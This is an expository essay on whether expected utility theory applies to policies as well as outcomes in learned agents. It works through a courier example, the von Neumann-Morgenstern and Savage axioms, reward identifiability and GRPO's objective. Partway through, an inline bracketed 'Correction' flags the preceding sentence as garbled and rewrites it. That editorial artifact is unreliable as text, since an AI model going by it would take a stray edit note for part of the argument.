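# Utility over policies and utility over consequences in learned agents

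## Policies, outcomes and expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible result of an act, weights each number by the probability of that result, and ranks acts by the total. Textbooks mostly apply it to single acts and to preferences about results. But people also have preferences about ways of behaving. Someone may want to be a person who keeps promises, almost regardless of the results. Similarly, engineers who train an artificial agent by machine learning run a procedure that selects a whole way of behaving, rather than choosing each act separately. This raises the questions of whether the mathematics of expected utility carries over from results to ways of behaving, and what it implies about a trained agent. Answering them requires a few definitions first.

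### The basic terms

A woman walks to work each morning. She sees that the sky is grey or clear, then takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. A *policy* is a complete rule that specifies what she does, or the probability of each thing she might do, after every sequence of observations she might make. "Take the umbrella on grey mornings and leave it on clear ones" is a policy, and so is "take it with probability 0.9 on grey mornings and leave it on clear ones". "Take the umbrella today" is only an act. A policy also includes what she would do in situations that never arise, such as after ten grey mornings in a row, even if she never sees such a run.

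A *history* is one full sequence of observations and actions that actually occurs, such as grey, take, clear, leave, and so on to Friday. An *outcome* is whatever the walker's preferences are about. Authors differ on whether that is an end result, such as arriving wet, or a whole history. In *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, Hänni (2023) thinks of each outcome as a complete history of the world. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) use finite sequences of observations and actions in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. In the everyday examples here, including the walker, outcomes are end results.

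A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes. If the chance of rain is 0.6, a woman who leaves her umbrella at home faces a lottery in which she gets wet with probability 0.6 and stays dry with her hands free with probability 0.4. A *mixture* is a random choice between two lotteries, or two policies, with known probabilities. If she tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, she has a 0.5 chance of being dry but carrying the umbrella, a 0.3 chance of being wet, and a 0.2 chance of being dry with her hands free. She could also mix policies by tossing the coin once, on Monday, to choose which of two policies to follow for the rest of the week.

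A policy and an environment together determine a lottery over histories. Bowling and colleagues describe an environment as a rule that gives the probability of each next observation after each history. To find the probability of a history, multiply the environment's probability for each observation and the policy's probability for each action. Suppose each morning is grey with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and the walker takes the umbrella with probability 0.9 on grey mornings and never on clear ones. The two-day history "grey, take, clear, leave" then has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.225. Repeating this calculation for every other two-day history gives the lottery. The *outcome map*, written D, is the function that takes each policy to the lottery it produces in a given environment.

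### The axioms

To calculate expected utility, an agent needs utilities that do more than put the outcomes in the right order, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. In the example, "dry and free" has a utility of 10, "dry but encumbered" 5 and "wet" 0. With a 0.6 chance of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. The distances between utilities therefore have to be meaningful, and it is not obvious where an agent would get them.

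In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the distances from preferences between lotteries. Write L ≼ M when the agent finds lottery M at least as good as L, and L ~ M when the agent is indifferent. For p between 0 and 1, pL + (1−p)M is the mixture that yields L with probability p and M otherwise. Their four axioms are:

- *Completeness*: for any L and M, either L ≼ M or M ≼ L, or both.
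- *Transitivity*: if L ≼ M and M ≼ N, then L ≼ N.
- *Continuity*: if L ≼ M ≼ N, there is some p for which M ~ pL + (1−p)N.
- *Independence*: for any N and any p above 0, L ≼ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≼ pM + (1−p)N.

The completeness axiom requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a hard case, which is whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty. If preferences are just choices, the axiom holds automatically, because the agent must do something. Most philosophers instead take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, and a rational person may have no judgement about how two options compare. Many decision theorists therefore require only that the agent could fill in the missing preferences without violating the other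 axioms.

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who starts with C, will pay a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She then has C again but is three pence poorer.

Continuity implies that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be worth accepting for a modest gain. Many people who balk at risking death for ten dollars would still take that risk by crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, as the encyclopedia entry points out.

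Bowling and colleagues illustrate the independence axiom with fruit. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip that gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a flip with the same odds that gives you a banana instead of the apple. The chocolate is common to both, so it should make no difference. People break this axiom in well-known cases without seeming foolish, and whether they are wrong to do so is still disputed.

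Expected utility theory also implicitly assumes that a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries is equivalent to the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. The walker who tosses a coin to decide whether to take her umbrella is therefore in the same position as a walker who faces the same three chances in a single draw. If she dislikes the toss itself, the description of her outcomes has to include that dislike.

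### The theorem and its proof

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that, for a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that L ≼ M exactly when the expected value of u under L is no greater than under M. The function u is the agent's outcome utility.

In a short proof, Hänni orders the outcomes from worst to best, A₁ to Aₙ. If the agent is indifferent between A₁ and Aₙ, she is indifferent between all lotteries, and u = 0 everywhere represents her preferences. Otherwise, A₁ and Aₙ can serve as the ends of a measuring scale. By continuity, for each outcome Aᵢ there is a probability pᵢ at which she is indifferent between Aᵢ for certain and a gamble that yields Aₙ with probability pᵢ and A₁ with probability 1 − pᵢ.

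Suppose a lottery gives each outcome Aᵢ with probability qᵢ, and each outcome is replaced by its equivalent gamble, which gives the best outcome with probability pᵢ and the worst otherwise. By independence, the agent is indifferent to each replacement, so by transitivity she is indifferent between the original lottery and the final one. The final lottery gives the best outcome with probability q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ and the worst otherwise. Of two lotteries in this form, she prefers the one with the larger chance of the best outcome, again by independence, because they differ only on a slice of probability where one gives the best outcome and the other the worst. She therefore ranks all lotteries by this sum, which is the expected value of u when u(Aᵢ) = pᵢ.

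The encyclopedia entry on decision theory illustrates this with a choice of holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. On a scale from 0 to 1, her utility u is 0 for Amsterdam, 3/4 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. A ticket with a 1/2 chance of Bangkok and a 1/4 chance of each of the others has an expected utility of 3/8 + 1/4 = 5/8. A ticket with a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff and Amsterdam otherwise has an expected utility of 3/5. The theorem therefore implies that she prefers the first ticket, even though she was never asked to compare the two.

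The values 0 and 1 at the ends were arbitrary. If Amsterdam got 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have to get 4, and every choice between lotteries would stay the same. In general, u is unique up to scale and zero point: any other function that represents the same preferences has the form a·u + b with a positive. So no outcome has an absolute utility, and these functions alone don't allow comparisons between people. Two travellers can have identical preferences even if one loves Cardiff and the other finds it merely the least bad option. This limit matters when Harsanyi's theorem combines several people's utilities into one.

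### Choices and machinery

The proof does not depend on how the agent arrives at her preferences. Hänni notes that the condition is purely behavioural, so an agent can satisfy it without the internal structure of a utility maximiser or any concept of utility. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* makes the same point about the version of the theory in which the agent supplies her own probabilities. It treats expected utility as a standard for assessing the results of decision procedures, and rational agents need only act as if they maximised it. A printed table with the right answer for every pair of lotteries would satisfy the axioms without calculating any expected utilities.

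Some philosophers use such theorems to argue that an agent whom we can represent as maximising expected utility really has the utilities in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility treats that as a separate and controversial premise. The same agent also fits other descriptions, including one on which her degrees of belief break the laws of probability and she does not maximise expected utility. We would need something besides her preferences to choose between these descriptions. For a trained agent, that means looking at how it works inside, because theorems about its choices cannot determine which description is right.

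### Three meanings of consequentialism

In ethics, consequentialism is the view that only the results of an act bear on whether it is right. Expected utility theory resembles this view but assumes much less, because outcomes can include anything the agent cares about, such as whether a lie was told and whether the agent or someone else told it. Philosophers have used this freedom to recast many duty-based theories as rankings of outcomes. Absolute prohibitions are harder to recast this way. If avoiding the death of an innocent person always comes first, the ranking violates the continuity axiom. It also has strange implications for everyday choices, since many ordinary acts carry a tiny chance of killing someone.

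Decision theorists use "consequentialism" for a condition on preferences: an agent values an option only by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, shows that whether an agent meets this condition can depend on what counts as an outcome. In Perea's example, you are arguing with your friend Barbara and have decided to leave. You would slam the door if you believed she would have shouted at you had you stayed, and leave quietly if you believed she would not have. Your preference depends on something that never happens, so it violates the condition if outcomes include only actual events. It satisfies the condition if outcomes also include what Barbara would have done, which is part of her policy but not of any history in which you leave.

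Caring only about outcomes is a weaker condition than maximising expected utility. Someone who ranks lotteries by their worst possible result meets it but violates independence. She prefers the better of two unequal prizes, but becomes indifferent when each is mixed with the same outcome worse than both. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived independence from consequentialism by also requiring that behaviour be consistent across all parts of a decision tree and that the choice of outcomes not depend on the tree's shape.

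With rich enough outcomes, the condition may rule out nothing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* concedes that any behaviour maximises expected utility for an agent whose basic desire is to behave in just that way. It replies that we usually know something about what agents want. For example, entrants in a world chess championship want to win, and with that assumption in place the theory can fail a test. The textbook also admits that rich outcomes can break the construction of u. I find this problem harder to dismiss than the worry that the condition is empty, and most presentations leave it out.

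[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and slips into the first person. It should read: "But the textbook also admits a real cost: rich outcomes can break the construction of u."]

Suppose a mother cares whether she hands out a treat by a fair draw or by her own decision. One of her outcomes is then "Ben gets the treat, and no draw took place". This outcome cannot be a prize in a lottery, because a lottery is a draw. She can hardly compare a lottery that includes it with anything else, so either completeness or most of the other axioms lose their appeal.

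Consequentialist planning, unlike either of these, is a way of computing a choice: the agent predicts the effects of several actions, compares them and takes the best. The money pump shows the difference that planning makes. Let the woman with cyclical preferences know all three offers in advance and reason backwards. At the last offer she would give up A for C, so accepting the second offer really means ending with C, three pence down. She prefers B to that, and will refuse the second offer. The first offer is therefore a straight choice between C and B less a penny, and she takes B and stops. Her preferences are as cyclical as before, but she loses one penny and not three, and she has something she prefers to what she started with. (The textbook goes on to construct a different series of offers that costs even a planner a penny for nothing.)

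"Consequentialism" in a trained agent here means planning, unless another sense is named. An agent can act like a planner without planning. For example, a chess player who has memorised an opening plays the same moves as a planner without predicting anything. Planning is also separate from the moral view that only results matter. Someone who holds that view may live by rules of thumb, and a planner may use all its foresight to avoid ever telling a lie.

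The axioms apply to anything an agent can mix, including policies, which it can mix by tossing a coin to choose between them. One could therefore have the agent rank policies themselves and assign each one a number U, its policy utility, without mentioning outcomes. Bowling and colleagues are uneasy about defining goals by behaviour in this way, because it seems to leave little role for intelligence beyond carrying out the policy that defines the goal.

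An outcome utility u and an outcome map D give every policy a value, which is the expectation of u under D(policy). But a ranking of policies need not have come from any such pair.

When an optimiser, such as gradient descent or natural selection, has picked a policy for its results, does the optimiser weigh the consequences, does the agent that runs the policy, or do both?

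## How a utility over outcomes ranks policies

An outcome utility u ranks policies by their value V(π), the expectation of u under the lottery D(π) that the policy π produces. Most of the peculiarities of this ranking arise because a policy's value depends only on its lottery.

### From a policy to a number

The first step in working out V(π) is the multiplication that gave the walker's two-day history its probability. Write e(o | h) for the probability that the environment produces observation o after history h, and π(a | h, o) for the probability that the policy then picks action a. The history o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ has probability

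D(π)(o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ) = ∏ᵢ e(oᵢ | o₁, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) · π(aᵢ | o₁, a₁, …, oᵢ),

with i running from 1 to n. An agent that changes its policy changes only the π factors. It can move probability from one history to another, but only as far as the e factors allow. The second step is a weighted sum over histories:

V(π) = Σₕ D(π)(h) · u(h).

If u depends only on how a history ends, the sum can run over end results instead of histories.

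Bowling and colleagues base their account of goals on two assumptions that fit this scheme. Assumption 1 is that any goal amounts to a set of preferences between lotteries over finite histories. These preferences are defined without reference to the environment, so someone can decide what she wants before she knows what world the agent will act in. The environment then limits which lotteries the agent can get. Assumption 2 extends the preferences to policies, based only on the histories the policies induce. An agent weakly prefers π₁ to π₂ in an environment if and only if there is some N such that, for every n ≥ N, it finds the lottery over n-step histories from π₁ at least as good as the one from π₂.

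The condition "for every n from N upwards" covers both goals with a deadline and goals that go on forever. But it can leave the agent's ranking of policies incomplete, even though the agent can compare any two lotteries. If one policy is ahead after every even number of steps and another is ahead after every odd number, the agent weakly prefers neither to the other. Bowling and colleagues present the condition as one simple way to handle endless histories, and mention others.

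Bowling and colleagues extend their account to histories observed by a designer, who holds the preferences and may observe things that the agent does not. For example, a delivery firm may learn that a parcel went missing even if the courier never does.

### The courier

Each morning a courier sees clear weather or a storm, with equal probability, and then travels by air or by road. The outcomes are the possible end results for the parcel, which are on time (u = 1), late (u = 0.6) and lost (u = 0). The parcel is always late if she goes by road. If she goes by air, it is on time in clear weather, but in a storm it is on time with probability 0.2 and lost with probability 0.8.

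There are four policies without randomisation. Write the clear-weather choice first, so that "air/road" means air in clear weather and road in a storm. Under air/air, three histories are possible:

- clear, air, on time: 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5
- storm, air, on time: 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1
- storm, air, lost: 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4

The parcel is therefore on time with probability 0.6 and lost with probability 0.4, so the value of air/air is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The same steps give the other three values.

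| Policy | On time | Late | Lost | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| air/road | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| air/air | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| road/road | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| road/air | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The best policy is air/road. A courier who had to choose before looking at the sky could get at most 0.6, so looking is worth 0.2 to her. A courier who follows road/air also looks at the sky, but she does worse than if she had chosen without looking.

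The policies air/air and road/road tie at 0.6, though their lotteries have nothing in common. Air/air loses two parcels in five, while road/road never loses any. The tie depends on u. If the courier valued a late parcel at 0.7, she would prefer road/road.

### What the courier is committed to

Other ties hold whatever u is. Suppose the courier moves to a region without storms. Air/road and air/air are then both certain to deliver on time, so they produce the same lottery and must have the same value. Her employer might still prefer a courier who would take the road in a storm, but no utility over what actually happens can express that preference. The tie breaks if even one morning in a hundred is stormy, since air/road is then worth 0.996 and air/air 0.992.

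*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple version of this case. Two policies both keep the agent in its starting state forever and differ only in what it would do in another state that it never enters. A utility function over policies can assign 1 to one policy and 0 to the other, but that difference cannot be derived from preferences between lotteries over histories. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar goal, for which the only acceptable policy takes a particular action in a state it never reaches, and correctly conclude that it violates Assumption 2. This counts against the goal only if one already accepts the assumption. The employer could also keep the assumption and expand her outcomes to include what the courier would have done, as in the quarrel with Barbara, but those outcomes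 would no longer be histories.

The value of a mixture of policies is the average of their values. This is easy to see when lotteries are written as vectors of probabilities, as Hänni does. With the outcomes in the order on time, late, lost, u is (1, 0.6, 0) and the lottery from air/road is (0.5, 0.5, 0). V is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the courier tosses a fair coin to choose between two policies, she averages their vectors, and so averages their values. A toss between air/road and road/air is worth 0.6. A mixture is never worth more than the better of its two policies, so a courier who ranks policies by V gains nothing by randomising, as long as the environment does not react to the policy itself.

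Averaging also rules out some rankings. A fair coin toss between air/road and road/air gives the same probabilities as one between air/air and road/road: on time 0.3, late 0.5, lost 0.2. The two tosses therefore tie for every u, so the values of air/road and road/air must add up to the same total as those of air/air and road/road. Here 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.6 + 0.6. No u can represent the ranking of an employer who likes couriers to vary their route with the weather, in either direction, and so ranks both air/road and road/air above the other two. Adding the weather and the route to the outcomes does not help, because one delivery reveals only one of the courier's two choices.

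The timing of the courier's coin toss matters. Suppose two days in a row are stormy. If she tosses once and sends both parcels by air on heads, she loses both with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. If she tosses each morning, each parcel has a 0.4 chance of being lost, and she loses both with probability 0.16. She sends half her parcels by air on average either way, but a client who can forgive one lost parcel but not two should care about the difference. Tossing each morning is also a mixture, but of four two-day plans instead of two, so its value is the average of those four plans' values.

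Subramani and colleagues study policies that depend only on the current state. They prove that two such policies produce the same lottery over histories exactly when they produce each transition between states equally often, in discounted expectation. The theorem does not cover the courier who tosses once, because she needs to remember the result on the second day, and these expected frequencies do not determine her lottery.

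### One utility in several environments, several utilities in one

The ranking depends on the environment as well as on u. Suppose a new aircraft raises the chance of arriving on time in a storm from 0.2 to 0.8. The courier's utility over outcomes has not changed, but air/air is now worth 0.9 and beats air/road, which is still worth 0.8. A change in the environment can also reorder the other policies without changing which is best. With the old aircraft, for example, air/air beats road/road only where storms come on fewer than half of mornings. An employer who gives the courier a policy instead of a utility may therefore have to replace that policy when the aircraft or the frequency of storms changes.

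Recovering u from the ranking is harder. Some rankings of policies are consistent with no u, and others with several. When an agent ranks every possible lottery, u is unique up to scale and zero point, but the policies available in one environment produce only some of those lotteries. In the original example, they produce enough to determine u. The tie between air/air and road/road means that a late parcel is exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of on time and a 0.4 chance of lost, so if on time is 1 and lost is 0, late must be 0.6.

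Without storms, no policy ever loses a parcel, so u(lost) could be 0 or −1,000 without changing the ranking. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a general result of this kind for agents whose preferences come from rewards, which are numbers attached to each step of a history. The order of the possible histories and the ranking of policies both stay the same if someone changes the rewards for steps the agent can never take, multiplies all rewards by a positive constant, or adds terms that cancel along the way and shift every history's total by the same amount.

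When outcomes are whole histories, two utilities can also differ in a less obvious way and still rank every policy alike. With the old aircraft, a parcel flown in a storm has a one in five chance of arriving on time and is otherwise lost, whatever the policy. Suppose a second courier values any flight in a storm at 0.2, whatever happens to the parcel, and agrees with the first about everything else. She assigns the same values to the four policies as the first courier does, although she does not care whether a parcel flown in a storm survives. With the new aircraft, air/air is worth 0.9 to the first courier, so she switches to it. It is still worth 0.6 to the second, who stays with air/road.

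This is a practical problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. An inferred reward may order policies just as the true one does under one set of transition probabilities and one discount rate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this does not guarantee that the two rewards will order policies the same way under all others, or even that they will share the same best policies. Similarly, no one could have predicted from a complete record of the couriers' choices with the old aircraft which of them would fly the new one through a storm.

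### A function of the expectation

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards it receives at each step, and its return is the sum of those rewards, usually discounted, along one history. Every history has a return, so any function f of the return is an outcome utility, and a policy's value is then E[f(return)]. This is easy to confuse with f(E[return]), which applies f after averaging. For example, suppose f is the square root, and one policy returns 0 or 100 with equal probability while another always returns 36. The first policy has an E[f(return)] of 5 and the second has 6, so the second ranks higher. Under f(E[return]), the first ranks higher, with about 7.1 against 6.

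- E[√return]: the gamble gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, the sure return gets 6.
- √E[return]: the gamble gets √50 ≈ 7.1, the sure return gets 6.

The second line takes the square root after the expectation. Because the square root is an increasing function, √E[return] ranks policies exactly as E[return] does, so the outcome utility behind the ranking is the return, not its square root. If f is flat or decreasing somewhere, or combines several expectations, there may be no outcome utility behind the ranking at all.

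Subramani and colleagues prove this with a small example. An agent chooses A, with a return of 1, or B, with a return of 0. Let f be 1 if the expected return is at least one half, and 0 otherwise. The policies "always A" and "toss a fair coin between A and B" both get 1, and "always B" gets 0. A utility over outcomes would place the coin toss exactly halfway between A and B, so it could not rank the coin toss equal to A while ranking A above B. The ranking given by f breaks independence, because mixing each of A and B half-and-half with A turns a strict preference into indifference. Such a ranking is realistic, since a firm that only cares whether at least half its parcels arrive on time ranks its couriers this way.

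A limit on an expected quantity can cause the same problem. Bowling and colleagues point this out for problems in which an agent maximises one expected total while keeping another above a minimum. Suppose the firm ranks policies by their chance of delivering on time, but ranks any policy that loses more than a fifth of parcels below all the others. It prefers road/road to air/air, which loses two fifths. If each is mixed equally with air/road, the mixture with air/air loses exactly a fifth, which is within the limit, and is on time with probability 0.55. The mixture with road/road is on time with probability only 0.25. The firm therefore prefers the mixture with air/air, reversing its original preference, even though both policies were mixed with the same third one.

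Researchers who work on agents with several objectives call u(E[return]) the *scalarised expected return* and E[u(return)] the *expected scalarised return*, where the return is now a list of totals, one for each objective. Maximising expected utility means maximising the second, as *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, though the two agree when u is linear. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a case in which they disagree, where the utility is the product of two returns. If we ignore a discount factor common to both policies, one policy returns 1 in each objective on every run. The other averages 1.5 in each, but on any single run one of its two returns is zero. The erratic policy therefore has the higher product of averages, 2.25 against 1, even though its average product is 0 and the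 steady policy's is 1.

The survey recommends the product of the averages when the same user runs the policy many times and the returns accumulate. It recommends the average of the products when each run stands alone, as for a patient who has one illness to treat. This advice is consistent with expected utility theory, because the outcome for a user who runs a policy many times is the whole series of runs. If we apply the square root to the average return of two independent runs, the earlier gamble between 0 and 100 is worth 6.04, against 6 for the sure return. With more runs, its value approaches 7.1. Applying the utility function to the expected return therefore closely approximates an outcome utility when the outcomes are long series of runs, but not for the patient, who has only one run.

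Despite this, research on multi-objective planning and learning more often uses the scalarised expected return. One obstacle to the alternative is that many standard methods rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a situation into the immediate reward and the value of what comes next. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that a non-linear utility cannot be split this way. With the square root as utility, an agent that has earned nothing so far should take the sure 36 over the gamble, but an agent that already has 100 should take the gamble, which gives it an expected utility of about 12.1, against 11.7 for the sure 36. The right choice therefore depends on past earnings, which a method that considers only future rewards ignores.

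The choice of training algorithm can also introduce a function of an expectation into the objective. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) analyses the training of language models on questions with checkable answers. A model answers each question correctly with some probability p, which is its expected reward when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Several common algorithms raise the average of h(p) over the questions, where h is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm. For the basic algorithm REINFORCE, h(p) is p, so the objective is an ordinary expected reward. For GRPO, a popular alternative, h(p) is close to arcsin(√p).

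Suppose one model is always right on the first of two equally common questions and right 20 per cent of the time on the second, and another model has the opposite strengths. Under arcsin(√p), both score 1.02. A policy that picks between them by a fair coin toss is right 60 per cent of the time on each question and scores 0.89. Any outcome utility that gave the two models the same score would give that score to the coin-toss policy too. GRPO's approximate objective therefore ranks policies in a way that no utility over single questions and answers can reproduce. A model that is always right still comes first under either function, so the algorithms differ in how they trade one question against another before a model reaches that point.

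### The real outcome map and the agent's estimate

So far the courier has known D, but in practice she has only an estimate of it. If she believes that flights in storms are on time with probability 0.8 when the true figure is 0.2, she will value air/air at 0.9 and choose it. Its real value is 0.6, which is 0.2 less than that of air/road. Her utilities haven't changed, and she still ranks policies correctly given her beliefs.

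Hammond, in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, describes the usual standard for such an agent. The agent attaches subjective probabilities to uncertain events, maximises expected utility, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule when it learns something new. Suppose the courier thinks the figures 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely. Her estimate for a flight in a storm is then 0.5, below the 0.6 she gets by road, so she chooses air/road. Then she hears that a colleague flew through a storm and arrived on time. By Bayes' rule the figure 0.8 now has probability 0.8, so her estimate rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and she switches to air/air. If the true figure is 0.2, she has switched to a worse policy even though she reasoned correctly from the evidence.

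A training process that scores policies by running them draws its histories from the real D of the training environment, without anyone having to write down an estimate of D. An agent that plans needs such an estimate, but its choices alone may not reveal what the estimate is. For example, a courier who flies through storms may value late parcels at 0.6 and believe that flights in storms usually arrive. Or she may know that most of them fail, but value a late parcel at only 0.1, so that even a 0.2 chance of being on time is better. Seeing the record of lost parcels would make her take the road only in the first case, where she was mistaken about the odds.

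## Applying the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem directly to policies

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem applies to a finite set of items when preferences over lotteries on those items satisfy the four axioms. The items are usually end results or histories, but they can also be policies. The theorem then gives each policy a utility U, without requiring an outcome utility or an outcome map.

### A utility for each policy

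Suppose the courier's employer ranks road/road best and road/air worst. She is indifferent between air/road for certain and a draw that gives road/road with probability 0.7 and road/air otherwise. She is also indifferent between air/air and the same kind of draw with probability 0.4. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, her policy utility U is 1 for road/road, 0.7 for air/road, 0.4 for air/air and 0 for road/air. She must then prefer a fair draw between road/road and road/air to air/air, because the draw's expected utility is 0.5.

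The theorem constrains only how her preferences between draws relate to her preferences between policies. The four numbers can be anything, so U could even rank the policies alphabetically. If she assigns any number U to each policy and ranks lotteries by their expected U, the ranking is complete and transitive because the real numbers are ordered. It satisfies independence because mixing two lotteries with the same third one shrinks the gap in expected U between them but never reverses it. It satisfies continuity because the expected U of a mixture changes continuously with the probability.

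The axioms do exclude some employers. For example, an employer who thinks it fair to draw lots might be indifferent between air/air and road/road but prefer a coin toss between them to either, which violates independence.

U is even less constrained when a policy can contain its own randomness. "Toss a coin each morning, then fly on heads and drive on tails" is a separate policy with its own U, so the employer can give it 5 while giving 0 to both air/air and road/road. A coin toss that chooses between air/air and road/road is a lottery over two policies, so its expected utility must be 0. But for a single delivery, both arrangements give each combination of weather and vehicle a probability of 0.25, and the same chances of the parcel arriving on time, late or never, so a utility function over outcomes would have to value them equally.

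### Savage's acts

The options in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) resemble policies much more closely. They are *acts*, which are functions from states of the world to consequences. A state specifies everything relevant that the agent is uncertain about and does not control. For the courier, three states are enough: no storm, a storm in which a flight would get through, and a storm in which it would not.

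| Policy | Clear | Storm, flight would arrive | Storm, flight would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| air/road | on time | late | late |
| air/air | on time | on time | lost |
| road/road | late | late | late |
| road/air | late | on time | lost |

The same approach works for a policy with many steps, provided each state specifies how the environment would respond to every possible sequence of actions. A deterministic policy then maps each state to one history.

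As Thornley notes in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), von Neumann and Morgenstern take the agent's probabilities as given, while Savage constructs them from the agent's preferences. To do so, Savage needs preferences over far more acts than most agents can choose. With three states and three consequences there are 27 acts, and the axioms require the courier to rank all of them, even though it can carry out only four.

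The missing acts matter because Savage says an agent prefers "on time" to "lost" if she prefers an act that yields "on time" in every state to one that yields "lost" in every state. The courier's only constant act is road/road, which is always late. No vehicle arrives on time when the road is slow and the flight would fail, and none loses the parcel in clear weather, so the employer would have to rank imaginary acts as well as the real policies. Savage also requires that the states divide into events of arbitrarily small probability. Three states are too few for this, but adding a long series of coin tosses to each state would fix the problem.

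In return, Savage's theorem yields a probability for each event and a utility for each consequence. A policy utility yields neither, so we can infer nothing from the employer's four numbers about how likely she thinks storms are or how much she minds a lost parcel.

One of Savage's axioms, the *sure-thing principle*, constrains even the four feasible policies. If two acts agree in some states, the preference between them must not depend on what they yield in those states. Air/air and road/air differ only in clear weather, when one delivers on time and the other late. Air/road and road/road differ in the same way, so an employer who prefers air/air to road/air must also prefer air/road to road/road. The employer with utilities of 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 prefers air/air to road/air, but she also prefers road/road to air/road. She violates Savage's axiom but satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's,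 because their theorem treats the policies as unrelated items and cannot take into account that two of them agree in a storm.

### Any policy can be optimal

Even if preferences have to be about histories, so that U must be the expectation of some outcome utility u, any policy can be optimal for some choice of u. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows how to construct such a u. At each step, it assigns 1 if the agent takes the action that the policy would take after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore gets 1 at every step, the maximum possible.

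For example, road/air is the worst of the courier's policies under the delivery utilities used so far. But if driving in clear weather and flying in a storm each have utility 1, and the other two combinations have utility 0, then road/air becomes the best policy. It is worth 1, while air/air and road/road are worth 0.5 each and air/road is worth 0.

The recipe needs a correction when the agent's actions can end the sequence. Suppose a courier has a three-day contract, and her policy is to fly on clear mornings and resign on stormy ones. If the first morning is stormy, resigning gives her a utility of 1 and ends the contract. Driving instead gives her 0 that morning but takes her to the second day, when following the policy gives her 1 in either weather. Half the time the second morning is clear, so she flies and can get another 1 on the third day. Her expected total from driving first is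 therefore 1.5, which is more than she gets by resigning, so the policy is not optimal under the utility function that was meant to make it optimal.

The solution is to set the utility to 0 at every step after the first departure from the policy. Driving on the stormy morning then gives her a total utility of 0, so resigning is best. Assigning 1 to each complete history that contains no departure and 0 to every other history works equally well here. If the sequence never ends whatever the agent does, the original recipe works without the correction.

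The recipe gives a weaker result for a policy that randomises. The value of a mixture is an average of the values of the policies it mixes, so no u can rank a courier's policy of tossing a coin every morning above every deterministic policy. At best, her policy ties for first place. A policy can also tie with another that differs from it only in situations that never arise.

### The same-vehicle ranking

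Shah's recipe chooses a new u for each policy, but a ranking needs one u that puts all the policies in the right order. Suppose an employer wants the client to know which vehicle to expect without checking the weather. She doesn't mind whether the courier always flies or always drives, so she sets U = 1 for air/air and road/road, and U = 0 for air/road and road/air. Her preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, as those defined by any U do. But no utility over histories produces them, however detailed the histories are. As the earlier comparison of coin tosses showed, under any such utility the values of air/air and road/road have the same sum as those of air/road and road/air, however common storms are, whereas the employer's U gives sums of 2 and 0.

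Shah's recipe can make air/air optimal, and with a different u it can make road/road optimal. But if a single u puts both of them first, the other two policies must add up to the same total. Neither can exceed the maximum, so all four tie. *Any policy can be optimal under some utility over histories, but not every ranking of policies comes from one.*

The gap widens quickly with the number of observations. For one delivery in two kinds of weather, there are four deterministic policies. A utility over histories can set three of their values freely, and those three determine the fourth. With ten kinds of weather, there are 1,024 deterministic policies but only 11 free values. These are the value of always driving and the gain or loss from flying instead in each of the ten kinds of weather. A utility over policies can set all 1,024 values independently.

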